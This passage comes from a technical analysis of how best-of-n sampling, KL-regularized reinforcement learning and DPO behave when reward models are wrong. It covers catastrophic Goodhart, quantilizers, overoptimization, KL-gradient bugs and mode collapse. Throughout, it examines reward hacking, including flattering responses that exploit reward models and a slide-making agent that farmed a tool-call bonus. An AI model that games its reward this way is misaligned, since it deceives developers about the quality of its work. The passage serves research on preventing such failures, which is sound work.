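Part of the gap comes from holding β fixed. The optimum's KL divergence from the reference model then rises from 0.252 to 2.98 nats under the mistaken reward. If the developer instead limits the divergence to best-of-3's 0.276 nats, the mistake raises C's probability only from 22% to 27.5%, which is still almost twice the best-of-3 figure.

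However wrong the reward model is, best-of-n can return a certain kind of response only if at least one of the n draws is of that kind. If the reference model produces such responses with probability p, best-of-n returns one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. So if the reference model produces a harmful response one time in a million, best-of-100 returns one at most one time in 10,000. This bound is weak for C, which has a reference probability of 0.05. At n = 50, best-of-n returns C 92% of the time.

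A participant, LawrenceC, connected this to the older idea of a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction 1/t of the reference distribution. The quantilizer achieves the highest expected reward among policies that cannot raise the expected value of any cost by more than a factor of t. LawrenceC described best-of-n as an approximation to it. KL-regularized reinforcement learning is also the best response to a worst case, but in that case the true reward is close to the proxy.

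### A million ordinary sentences and one bad one

In LawrenceC's example, a million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a mistaken reward of 100,000. A developer who keeps only sentences with rewards above 99 gets the adversarial one about once in 10,000 answers. LawrenceC thought it very tricky, perhaps impossible, to set a KL penalty that improves the output without making the model repeat the adversarial sentence over and over.

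The calculation supports this, assuming that the reference model gives every sentence the same probability. Best-of-100 gives almost the same result as keeping only sentences with rewards above 99, although the two methods are different.

| Policy | Probability of the adversarial sentence | Average reward of the ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0001% | 50 |
| Rewards above 99 only | 0.01% | 99.5 |
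| Best-of-100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Tilted, β = 21,700 | 0.01% | 50.04 |
| Tilted, β = 7,235 | 50% | 50.12 |

No value of β works. A penalty strong enough to suppress the adversarial sentence leaves the ordinary ones almost unchanged. When the penalty is weak enough for the ordinary sentences to improve by an eighth of a point, half the output is adversarial.

Buck's claim concerned policies with the same reward, so that comparison matters too. Best-of-100 has an average reward of 109 when the adversarial sentence is counted at its mistaken value. The tilted distribution with the same average produces the adversarial sentence 0.059% of the time, six times as often as best-of-100. Its ordinary sentences still average only 50.05, so nearly all of its gain in reward comes from the mistaken value.

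Small errors in the ranking can reverse the result. Suppose the three responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.01, where B is really the best answer and C is a flattering one that the reward model slightly overrates. Best-of-10 returns C 40% of the time, because C wins whenever it appears. The tilted distribution with the same average reward returns C only 17% of the time, because a difference of 0.01 hardly affects its weights. Best-of-n therefore does better when the reward model makes large errors on rare responses, but the tilted distribution does better when the errors are small and among the leading responses. This supports the careful form of Buck's claim, that the comparison needs an assumption about the errors, but not the broader claim that a shared target makes the methods equally safe.

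### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues study large errors in general by writing the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error, and asking what happens to the utility as optimization increases. If the reward is heavy-tailed, their construction, described earlier, gives a policy that reaches any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the utility is light-tailed, this policy is barely more useful than the reference model, because a tiny divergence can barely change the average of a light-tailed quantity. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

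The KL penalty works well if the error has a light tail and is independent of the utility. The weight exp((utility + error)/β) is the product of a factor for the utility and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, the optimum tilts the distribution of utility exactly as it would if the reward had no error. The error uses up some of the KL divergence but does no other harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as the utility has no upper bound.

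They also show that selecting responses above a reward threshold fails when errors are heavy-tailed, so the failure isn't specific to the KL penalty. To illustrate, suppose half of the reference model's responses are good, with utility 1, and half are useless, with utility 0. Each response's reward is its utility plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Keeping the responses with rewards above 2, which is the top 62.5%, raises the share of good ones to 80%. Raising the threshold further mostly selects for larger errors, so the share falls to 69% above 3, 55% above 11, and 50.5% above 101, which only about one response in 10,000 passes.

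Best-of-n behaves the same way as n grows, so using ranks doesn't protect it from errors that dominate the top of the ranking. With heavy-tailed errors, best-of-n with a small n is still useful, but the tilted distribution doesn't exist for any β because its normalizing constant Z is infinite. Step 2 of the argument therefore fails completely for these errors.

Whether the error is independent of utility matters as much as the shape of its tail. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility, yet only responses in that range have much chance of a very high score. As selection becomes stricter, the average utility approaches 1, because selection favours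 the best responses in the range. The paper gives the limit as 0, but its conclusion still holds because utility stops improving however strict the selection. Tilting with a very small β leads to the same limit.

Because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependent errors cause the overoptimization other researchers have measured. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked despite faulty rewards. They also doubt that training would usually find the worst policies at near-zero divergence. They think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, which would allow real improvement.

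### Bounding the reward

Developers may be able to remove the gap by limiting the reward. LawrenceC made an exception for clipping when raising the problem, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If the developer in the running example caps rewards at 2, C's mistaken reward of 10 becomes 2 and the optimal policy returns to its old probabilities. In the example with a million sentences, capping rewards at 100 and setting β to 1 gives the adversarial sentence a probability of 0.01% and the ordinary sentences an average reward of 99, practically the same result as best-of-100.

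Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that a response has some desired property. With β = 1, the tilt then multiplies each response's reference probability by that estimate and rescales. Because no estimate exceeds 1, this caps how much more likely any response can become, as best-of-n does. If the average estimate over the reference model's responses is 1%, no response can become more than 100 times as likely.

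A developer can also replace the reward with the logarithm of its rank, log F. For continuous rewards, the optimum is then exactly the best-of-n distribution, as derived earlier. This is the strongest reply because it shows that reinforcement learning can have the same protection as best-of-n. The target depends on which function of the reward the method maximizes, not on whether the method changes the model's weights. The transformation also gives reinforcement learning best-of-n's weakness with near-ties.

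Limiting rewards has a drawback when large rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1, apparently without harm. A cap also doesn't help when a bad response that should score low gets the maximum. With rewards capped at 2, C still makes up 21% of the answers.

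### How each method spreads its divergence over prompts

Even with a well-behaved reward, best-of-n and the tilted distribution differ when there is more than one prompt. If the reference model rarely repeats a response, the KL divergence of best-of-n is nearly the same on every prompt, whatever the rewards are. The divergence of the tilted distribution, with a single β for all prompts, depends on how much the rewards vary on each prompt. When the tilt is small, doubling the spread of the rewards on a prompt quadruples the divergence.

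Suppose a model receives two prompts, and the reference model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer to each. The rewards for the good and bad answers differ by 0.5 on an ordinary prompt and by 5 on a dangerous one, where the bad answer would help someone do harm.

| | Tilted, β = 1 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers, ordinary prompt | 37.8% | 12.5% |
| Bad answers, dangerous prompt | 0.7% | 12.5% |
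| KL, ordinary prompt | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| KL, dangerous prompt | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The average divergence is about the same for both methods, 0.34 and 0.32 nats. The tilted distribution is much safer here because it concentrates the change on the prompt where the reward model's scores differ widely. Best-of-3 changes the answers to both prompts equally and gives a harmful answer to one dangerous prompt in eight.

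If the reward model's scores for the dangerous prompt are reversed, the tilted distribution gives the harmful answer 99.3% of the time and best-of-3 gives it 87.5%. So whether a single β is safer depends on whether large reward differences reflect high stakes or faulty scores. In the forum discussion, Buck had already agreed that the KL divergence varies between prompts under reinforcement learning, but saw no reason to expect either method to exploit the reward more. The example supports that view if nothing is known about the reward model. Developers usually know something about it, for instance that it is well tested on requests for dangerous information and poorly tested on unusual languages.

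Developers can also remove most of this difference by dividing the rewards on each prompt by their standard deviation, which makes the divergence roughly equal across prompts, at least for a small tilt. They would then lose the extra caution on high-stakes prompts.

### Different rewards and different strengths

The argument assumes that the methods receive the same reward and optimize it equally hard, which is often false. A DPO run may learn from a public set of comparisons, while a reinforcement learning run uses a program that checks answers and best-of-n uses a separately trained reward model. Any difference in safety between the resulting systems may then come from what their developers rewarded rather than from the methods.

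Best-of-n is hard to make as strong as reinforcement learning because its divergence from the reference model grows only with the logarithm of n. A reinforcement learning run can move a policy 20 nats from the reference model, and best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion draws per answer to move as far. Erik Jenner suggested in the forum discussion that filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. On this view, best-of-n would lose its practical safety advantage if n were large enough.

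Whether best-of-n's limited strength counts in its favour depends on what one holds fixed. For a developer who would be content with best-of-16, the limit is a protection, because no reward model can make a rare harm more than 16 times as common. Christiano's comparison holds usefulness fixed, so a weaker method has to reach the same usefulness some other way. Buck argued along these lines that RLHF is probably safer than prompt engineering, which steers a model through carefully written instructions. RLHF gets more useful work out of a given model, so a developer who needs a certain level of performance can reach it with a less capable model. This argument doesn't use the tilted distribution, and it would hold even if the methods had quite different targets.

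## Finite draws and finite preference data

A best-of-n sampler has only n draws per answer, so its policy stays close to the reference model when n is too small. All three methods also learn from a limited number of comparisons. Having too few leaves errors in the reward, which do more damage the harder a method optimizes it.

### What n draws can reach

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model can't exceed log n. For 1,000 draws, the formula given earlier gives a tighter bound of 5.9 nats. If rewards are normally distributed, increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million raises the average gain in reward only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations.

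Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, extend the limit to soft best-of-n. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the divergence is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β))].

The bound approaches log n as β goes to zero and R/β as n grows. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, it is 2.24 nats for 10 draws and 4.86 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 5.

A rare response with reference probability p has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1/p draws and about a 95% chance in 3/p draws. This applies to both a brilliant proof and text that fools the reward model, so limiting the number of draws limits both benefit and harm.

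### Why training gets further

Training is not bound by the log n limit because it changes the distribution that later samples come from. Suppose a developer draws four responses per prompt from the reference model, keeps the best, and retrains the model until it reproduces the best-of-4 distribution exactly. Best-of-4 from the new model is best-of-16 from the reference model, because (F⁴)⁴ = F¹⁶. Ten such rounds give best-of-1,048,576, which is about 12.9 nats from the reference model, and users still need only one draw per answer. Reinforcement learning takes smaller steps, but they compound in the same way, since an initially rare response can become common enough for later updates to reinforce it.

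Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that sampling from the tilted distribution without training can take many draws. Rejection sampling, the draw-until-approved method described earlier, can need about exp(R/β) draws per answer, or about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Reinforcement learning with the same β instead tries to store the tilted distribution in the model's weights.

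Best-of-n is therefore often the weaker optimizer at practical values of n, but at equal strength it is no safer than this kind of retraining. Best-of-100 rarely returns the earlier harmful answer, which has a reference probability of one in a million. If the reward model ranks that answer above all others, ten perfect rounds of retraining raise its frequency to 65%, and so does best-of-1,048,576.

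### Too many draws

Extra draws never lower the average true reward when selection uses a perfect reward, but they can when it uses a learned one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n on school mathematics problems with a small Llama model and an open reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

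Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The highest of many imperfect scores likewise tends to be an overestimate, and more draws make it more likely that the top score is due to error. They prove that if the true reward is bounded, its average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

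A simple example shows where the turn comes from. Let a response's true reward equal its rank F under the reward model, except that the top 1% are worthless responses that the reward model badly overrates. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

[n/(n + 1)] × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

A single draw gives 0.490. The average peaks at 0.814 at n = 9 and n = 10, then falls to 0.359 at n = 100, which is worse than a single draw. If the worthless share is ε instead of 1%, the best n is roughly 1/√ε. Developers usually don't know ε, so Khalaf and colleagues propose estimating the best n by scoring a sample of responses with a trusted judge, such as a stronger and more expensive reward model.

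Yu and colleagues instead change the score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the reward to penalize unusual responses. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On the harder tasks, selecting by the prediction error alone gave 22.1% at n = 512, compared with 11.0% for the combined score, which suggests that the reward model made selection worse on those tasks.

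### Best-of-n judged by average reward

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method can do if it can only sample responses from the reference model and score them with an imperfect reward model. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. A method's regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of some better policy π*.

The answer depends on coverage, C, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π*. If the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time and π* gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, C is 100. For every method there is some problem on which its regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.025.

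For best-of-n, the regret is at most of the order of

RC log(R/ε²)/n + √(nε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because the draws become more likely to include a response as good as one from π*. The second term rises, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error on its answers can be up to nε². The best n balances the two terms and leaves a regret that grows as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's regret grows as ε. In the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms and taking R = 1, the regret is 0.22 for best-of-n and 0.10 for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n removes this gap in general.

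The gap closes if π* never makes a response more than about C times as likely as the reference model does. This condition holds when answers are either right or wrong and π* is the reference model restricted to right answers, so tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. The tilted distribution is not better in general, since it can also miss the optimal rate for every value of β.

To reach the optimal rate, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which penalizes a policy more heavily for making rare responses much more likely. The resulting policy weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so the weight grows linearly with the reward rather than exponentially. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken with more draws. They tested it with the model Phi-3-Mini on the same kind of school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 draws. With their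 weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With their strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%. The comparison favours the new method because they tuned its penalty but not n.

### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Adam Block is an author of both papers, which differ in what they measure. Sriraman and Block judge a policy by its win rate against the reference model, and a reward model by how often it orders two of the reference model's responses wrongly. If that error rate is ε, the shortfall in win rate is at most of the order of

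nε log(1/ε) + (the part of π* that n draws can't reach).

The second term is the amount by which π*(y) exceeds M times π_ref(y), summed over all responses for which it is positive, where M = n/log(1/ε). Sriraman and Block also prove that no method that only draws and scores responses can do better in general, apart from the logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore essentially optimal for win rate.

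The two results don't contradict each other. Suppose most responses have true rewards between 0 and 1, but one in 1,000 has a reward of 1,000. A policy that always returns the exceptional response has a win rate of 99.95%. One that always returns an ordinary response at the 99th percentile has a win rate of 99%, but its average reward is about 1 instead of 1,000. Huang and colleagues' bad cases for best-of-n depend on rare responses that greatly affect average reward. Such responses hardly affect win rates, so best-of-n doesn't have a poor win rate in those cases.

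Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure, because people only supply comparisons and the size of a reward is partly an artefact of the Bradley–Terry model. This is a good argument for chat quality but a weaker one for safety, where severity matters. Win rate counts a disastrous answer and a slightly clumsy one each as a single loss, so a policy that produces a disaster once in 1,000 answers can still have an excellent win rate. Sriraman and Block also show that accurate rankings don't guarantee a small regret in average reward.

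Their guarantee also covers opponents other than the reference model, but the reward model's error then counts up to L times as much, where L is the largest ratio of the opponent's probability to the reference model's. L can be very large for long answers from a different model, so the guarantee is weak for the common benchmarks that compare a model with a stronger one.

Even when measured by win rate, best-of-n gets worse if n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose drawing N responses, keeping the top 1/M of them, and returning one of those at random. As N grows, this approaches the quantilizer described earlier. N then affects only how accurately the sampler finds the cut-off, and M alone sets how hard it optimizes. In the example with 1% worthless responses, choosing at random from the top tenth of 1,000 draws gives an average true reward of 0.850, while best-of-1,000 gives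 practically zero.

Sriraman and Block describe this as eliminating reward hacking, which is true in that extra draws no longer do harm. But the developer still has to choose M, and with M = 100 in the example, nearly every answer would come from the worthless 1%.

### How much optimization the comparisons support

All these results take the reward model's error as given. In practice, that error depends partly on the number of comparisons, M. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) derives a limit on what M comparisons can achieve with a KL budget of K nats.

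In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows neither the rewards nor the future prompt. A policy sees the prompt and the results of the comparisons, and chooses a response. Its average gain in gold reward over a policy that ignores the rewards is then at most

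σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

One of the proof's two bounds on the gain uses the KL budget K. The derivation of the tilted distribution showed that no policy's average reward minus β times its divergence can exceed β log Z, and the proof uses an equivalent inequality. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ and measured from their mean, β log Z is σ²/(2β), so the gain is at most βK + σ²/(2β) for every β > 0. Setting β = σ/√(2K) minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

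A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. Choosing a response outside the dataset gains nothing on average, because the data contain no information about it. Only about 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, so the gain can't exceed the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

If M is 300,000 and p is one in 1,000, the data limit equals a budget of 6.4 nats, or best-of-n with about 1,600 draws, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 8.7 nats and the maximum gain to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound if annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and both K and p√(2M) are large. Noisy Bradley–Terry choices don't change the form of the law.

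The theorem explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, the proxy is the average gold reward given the data. Averaged over a policy's choices, the proxy therefore equals the average gold reward of those choices, so a larger budget never lowers the average gold reward. The declines that Yu and colleagues measured require a reward model that is overconfident about responses unlike its training data.

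### One law for best-of-n and tilting

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 4-billion-parameter language model and used the gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of these data, starting from 600 comparisons. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any optimization strength.

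They fitted the peak gain with a + b√(log M) and compared three alternatives. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for the smallest proxy.

| Labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Exact labels, tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| Noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
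| Noisy labels, tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |

In the noisy runs, a third of the labels differed from the exact ones. The larger proxies gave similar results, with R² between 0.970 and 0.989 for exact labels. Strongly diminishing returns are therefore well established, but the formula is less certain. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by only about 4% of its range, and with the smallest proxy, statistical tests couldn't distinguish a √(log M) fit from a log M fit.

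The near-identical fits for best-of-n and tilting support the claim that a shortage of comparisons limits both methods in the same way when they use the same reward model. However, the experiment did not involve training a policy. The tilted policy was a reweighting of the same 8,192 responses, so it could move at most log 8,192 = 9.0 nats, and training errors could not affect it. The experiment therefore compares two targets under a flawed reward but does not test the process of reaching them.

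### When DPO needs more comparisons

DPO can need more comparisons than reinforcement learning to learn the same reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* for a case where both methods can represent their targets exactly and so would agree with unlimited data.

The difference arises because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token in turn. Suppose an answer starts with "Yes" or "No", and neither word earns reward itself. After "Yes", half of the reference model's continuations earn a reward of 1, and after "No" only a tenth do. With β = 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of "Yes" by (0.5e + 0.5)/(0.1e + 0.9) = 1.59. DPO must learn this shift in the odds of the first word, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward, while a reward model only has to learn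 which continuations are good.

In the theorem, responses have two tokens, and d numerical features describe the first. The true reward for that token is sparse, meaning it depends on only k of these features, with k much smaller than d. DPO's target for the first token generally involves all d features. With M comparisons, the squared error in DPO's reward differences is at least of order d/M once M reaches about d². A reward model that can use at most k features achieves a squared error of order (k log d)/M. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, these rates are 0.001 and 0.00007, ignoring constants.

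This advantage requires searching for the right k features, which is computationally hard in general. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, but its guaranteed error is only of order √(k log d/M), or 0.008 in the same example, compared with 0.001 for DPO. This guarantee is never better than DPO's error where the lower bound for DPO applies, because √(k log d/M) is larger than d/M once M is at least d². The theorem therefore proves a gap only for the estimator that is hard to compute, although the practical one may do better than its guarantee. If the model is linear in whole responses instead of tokens, the gap disappears, because the reward model and the policy then have the same parameters.

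The sparsity assumption has some support. Shi and colleagues cite a fine-tuned reward model that needed only 4% to 8% of its features. They also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. As the data became scarcer, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, both for general quality and for safety. This is a small test on an old model, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't search for sparse solutions, but the test shows that two methods with the same optimum can learn different rewards from the same few thousand comparisons.

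## Optimization dynamics

Even with an exact reward, reinforcement learning moves the policy toward the tilted distribution in small steps, and developers usually stop training before the policy reaches it. The final policy therefore depends on the path taken during training as well as on the tilted distribution.

### Gradient steps in the running example

A language model computes a number for each option, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose each of the three responses A, B and C has its own logit. One exact gradient step on the penalized objective changes the logit of a response y by

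step size × π(y) × [s(y) − average of s],

where s(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the reward minus the penalty on that response. The factor π(y) appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so a response it rarely produces gets little reinforcement.

At the start, all the log-ratios are zero and the average reward is 0.35. With a step size of 2, the first step lowers A's logit by 0.49 and raises B's by 0.325 and C's by 0.165. B's logit rises more than C's, even though C has the higher reward, because B is five times as common. In a tilted distribution, C's logit would rise twice as much relative to A's as B's would. The table compares the policies after one and two steps with the tilted distributions that have the same KL divergence.

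| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, any β | 0.514 | 0.415 | 0.071 | 0.556 | 0.076 |
| Tilted, same KL | 0.532 | 0.344 | 0.124 | 0.592 | 0.076 |
| Two steps, β = 1 | 0.461 | 0.449 | 0.089 | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| Tilted, same KL | 0.488 | 0.362 | 0.150 | 0.662 | 0.123 |
| Two steps, β = 0 | 0.297 | 0.614 | 0.089 | 0.792 | 0.348 |
| Tilted, same KL | 0.351 | 0.397 | 0.252 | 0.900 | 0.348 |

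Each time, the policy puts too much probability on B and too little on C for the distance it has moved. With β = 1, further steps correct this and the policy converges to the tilted distribution. With β = 0, the policy answers mostly B for a while before it moves to C.

The natural gradient corrects for how strongly each logit affects the distribution. This removes the factor π(y), so each step adds the step size times s(y) to each logit. Without a penalty, t steps of size η then multiply each reference probability by exp(ηt × r(y)), which gives exactly the tilted distribution with β = 1/(ηt). *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealized dynamics. Early stopping can therefore replace the KL penalty exactly, but only with some algorithms. PPO and its relatives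 use ordinary gradients through a network with shared weights, and they are not guaranteed to produce tilted distributions during training.

Real steps are also noisy, because the algorithm samples only a few responses per prompt. With four draws from the reference model, there is an 81% chance that C doesn't appear. If the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the others in the batch, as many do, a batch without C leaves C's logit unchanged while the other logits move. Suppose the policy has reached probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 for A, B and C, and the four draws are B, B, B and A. A step of size 2 raises B's logit and lowers A's, and C's probability falls from 5% to 3.6%, although C is the best response. C's logit still rises on average, because C occasionally appears in a batch.

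A training run may never sample a much rarer response. If it visits a prompt 20 times and draws 16 responses each time, it has a 0.03% chance of sampling a response with a probability of one in a million. The policy can still learn to produce that response if similar ones earn high rewards on other prompts, or if the response becomes more likely in stages.

### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Some runs do not move toward the tilted distribution, because the training program computes the KL penalty's gradient incorrectly. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the weights affects both the log-ratios and how often each response occurs. If a program estimates the divergence from a batch of samples and differentiates the estimate, it captures only the effect on the log-ratios. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos,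 2025) analyzes the consequences for the common estimates.

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio itself, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Its gradient averages to zero, because the probabilities must always sum to 1. The program then applies no penalty at all, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, which leaves the average unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy. Differentiating this version gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses. Its optimum is

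π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In the running example with β = 1, the mistaken optimum has λ = 2.113 and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.331, 0.225 and 0.444. The tilted distribution gives them 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, so the error more than doubles the frequency of C. With β = 10, the two optima agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. With β = 0.1, the tilted distribution returns A, the worst response, about three times in 100 million answers, while the mistaken optimum returns it 3.5% of the time. The mistaken penalty is large when the policy drops any response that is common under the reference model, so as β shrinks, the probability of a bad response falls only in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β. If A were harmful, this one-line coding error would matter far more here than the choice between reinforcement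 learning and DPO.

Tang and Munos found these gradients in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. In simulations with 100 possible responses, runs with the popular estimate converged to the mistaken optimum. Runs with a correct gradient stopped short of the tilted distribution, but got closer to it with more samples per step. Noise alone can therefore keep a run with a fixed step size from ever reaching its target.

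The error had little effect when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. The popular gradient estimate and the correct one gave similar rewards at each KL divergence, probably because the policy stayed near the reference model, where the two divergences are almost equal. The error mattered much more when they trained the same kind of model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from the target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the popular one made little progress.

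Programs often add up the penalties on a long response token by token and leave out how an early token changes the divergence of later ones. For the popular estimate, the resulting update is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, so the formula with λ does not describe the end point either.

A training program can subtract the estimate of the KL divergence from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or include it in the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the consequences by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

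| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient of the intended penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| Less noisy version | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| Less noisy version | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

GRPO popularized the last of these, which was stable but performed worse than the correct version. For the Qwen model with β = 0.05, the correct version scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college-level science questions, in relative terms. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues measured capability, not safety, but all four set-ups used the same stated objective and reward.

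### Training with little or no penalty

The shared optimum requires β to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to recipes that drop the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 developers removed theirs to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. Lambert also shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, which he considers healthy. The reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated.

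Developers of tool-using models still limit the size of each update. Their sampling software often runs a slightly older or numerically different copy of the model than the one being trained, so the training program ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. These limits don't pull the policy back to the reference model, so they don't restore the tilted distribution as a target.

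When rewards are 0 and 1, even a moderate-sounding β is tiny. At β = 0.04, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a right answer by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so almost every sample would be correct on any problem the reference model occasionally solves. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that training with β = 0.04 delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. If the rewards were on the same 0-to-1 scale, the optimal policy can't explain the lower accuracy. The penalty more likely slowed training or limited exploration.

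Without a KL penalty, the quality of the final model depends largely on when training stops. *Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slide presentations with β = 0. The checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from step 200 was usable. Later in the run, the agent collapsed into calling a single tool that reviewed the slides, because every successful call earned a bonus of 0.01 and the call always succeeded. The average training reward kept rising from −1 towards 0 during the collapse, so a developer who looked only at reward would have kept the later model. The paper attributes the collapse to the missing penalty and the bonus, among other causes.

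When β = 0 and several policies earn the maximum reward, the algorithm determines which one training reaches. Shenfeld and colleagues, cited by Lambert, found that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. This may partly explain why developers can drop the penalty, but it offers no guarantee, as the slide-making agent shows.

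### How runs lose variety

After reinforcement learning, models often give fewer kinds of answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the optimal policy itself lacks diversity. A run that collapses may therefore have converged to its optimum. With β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between an answer with a reward of 1.00 and one with a reward of 0.99 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions at any β, so lowering β doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

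*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes changing the target by raising the reward of good but rare answers until the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. In the running example, if B and C were equally good, C would need an extra reward of β log 5 to match B's probability, since B is five times as likely under the reference model. In the paper's experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the change increased variety without lowering quality.

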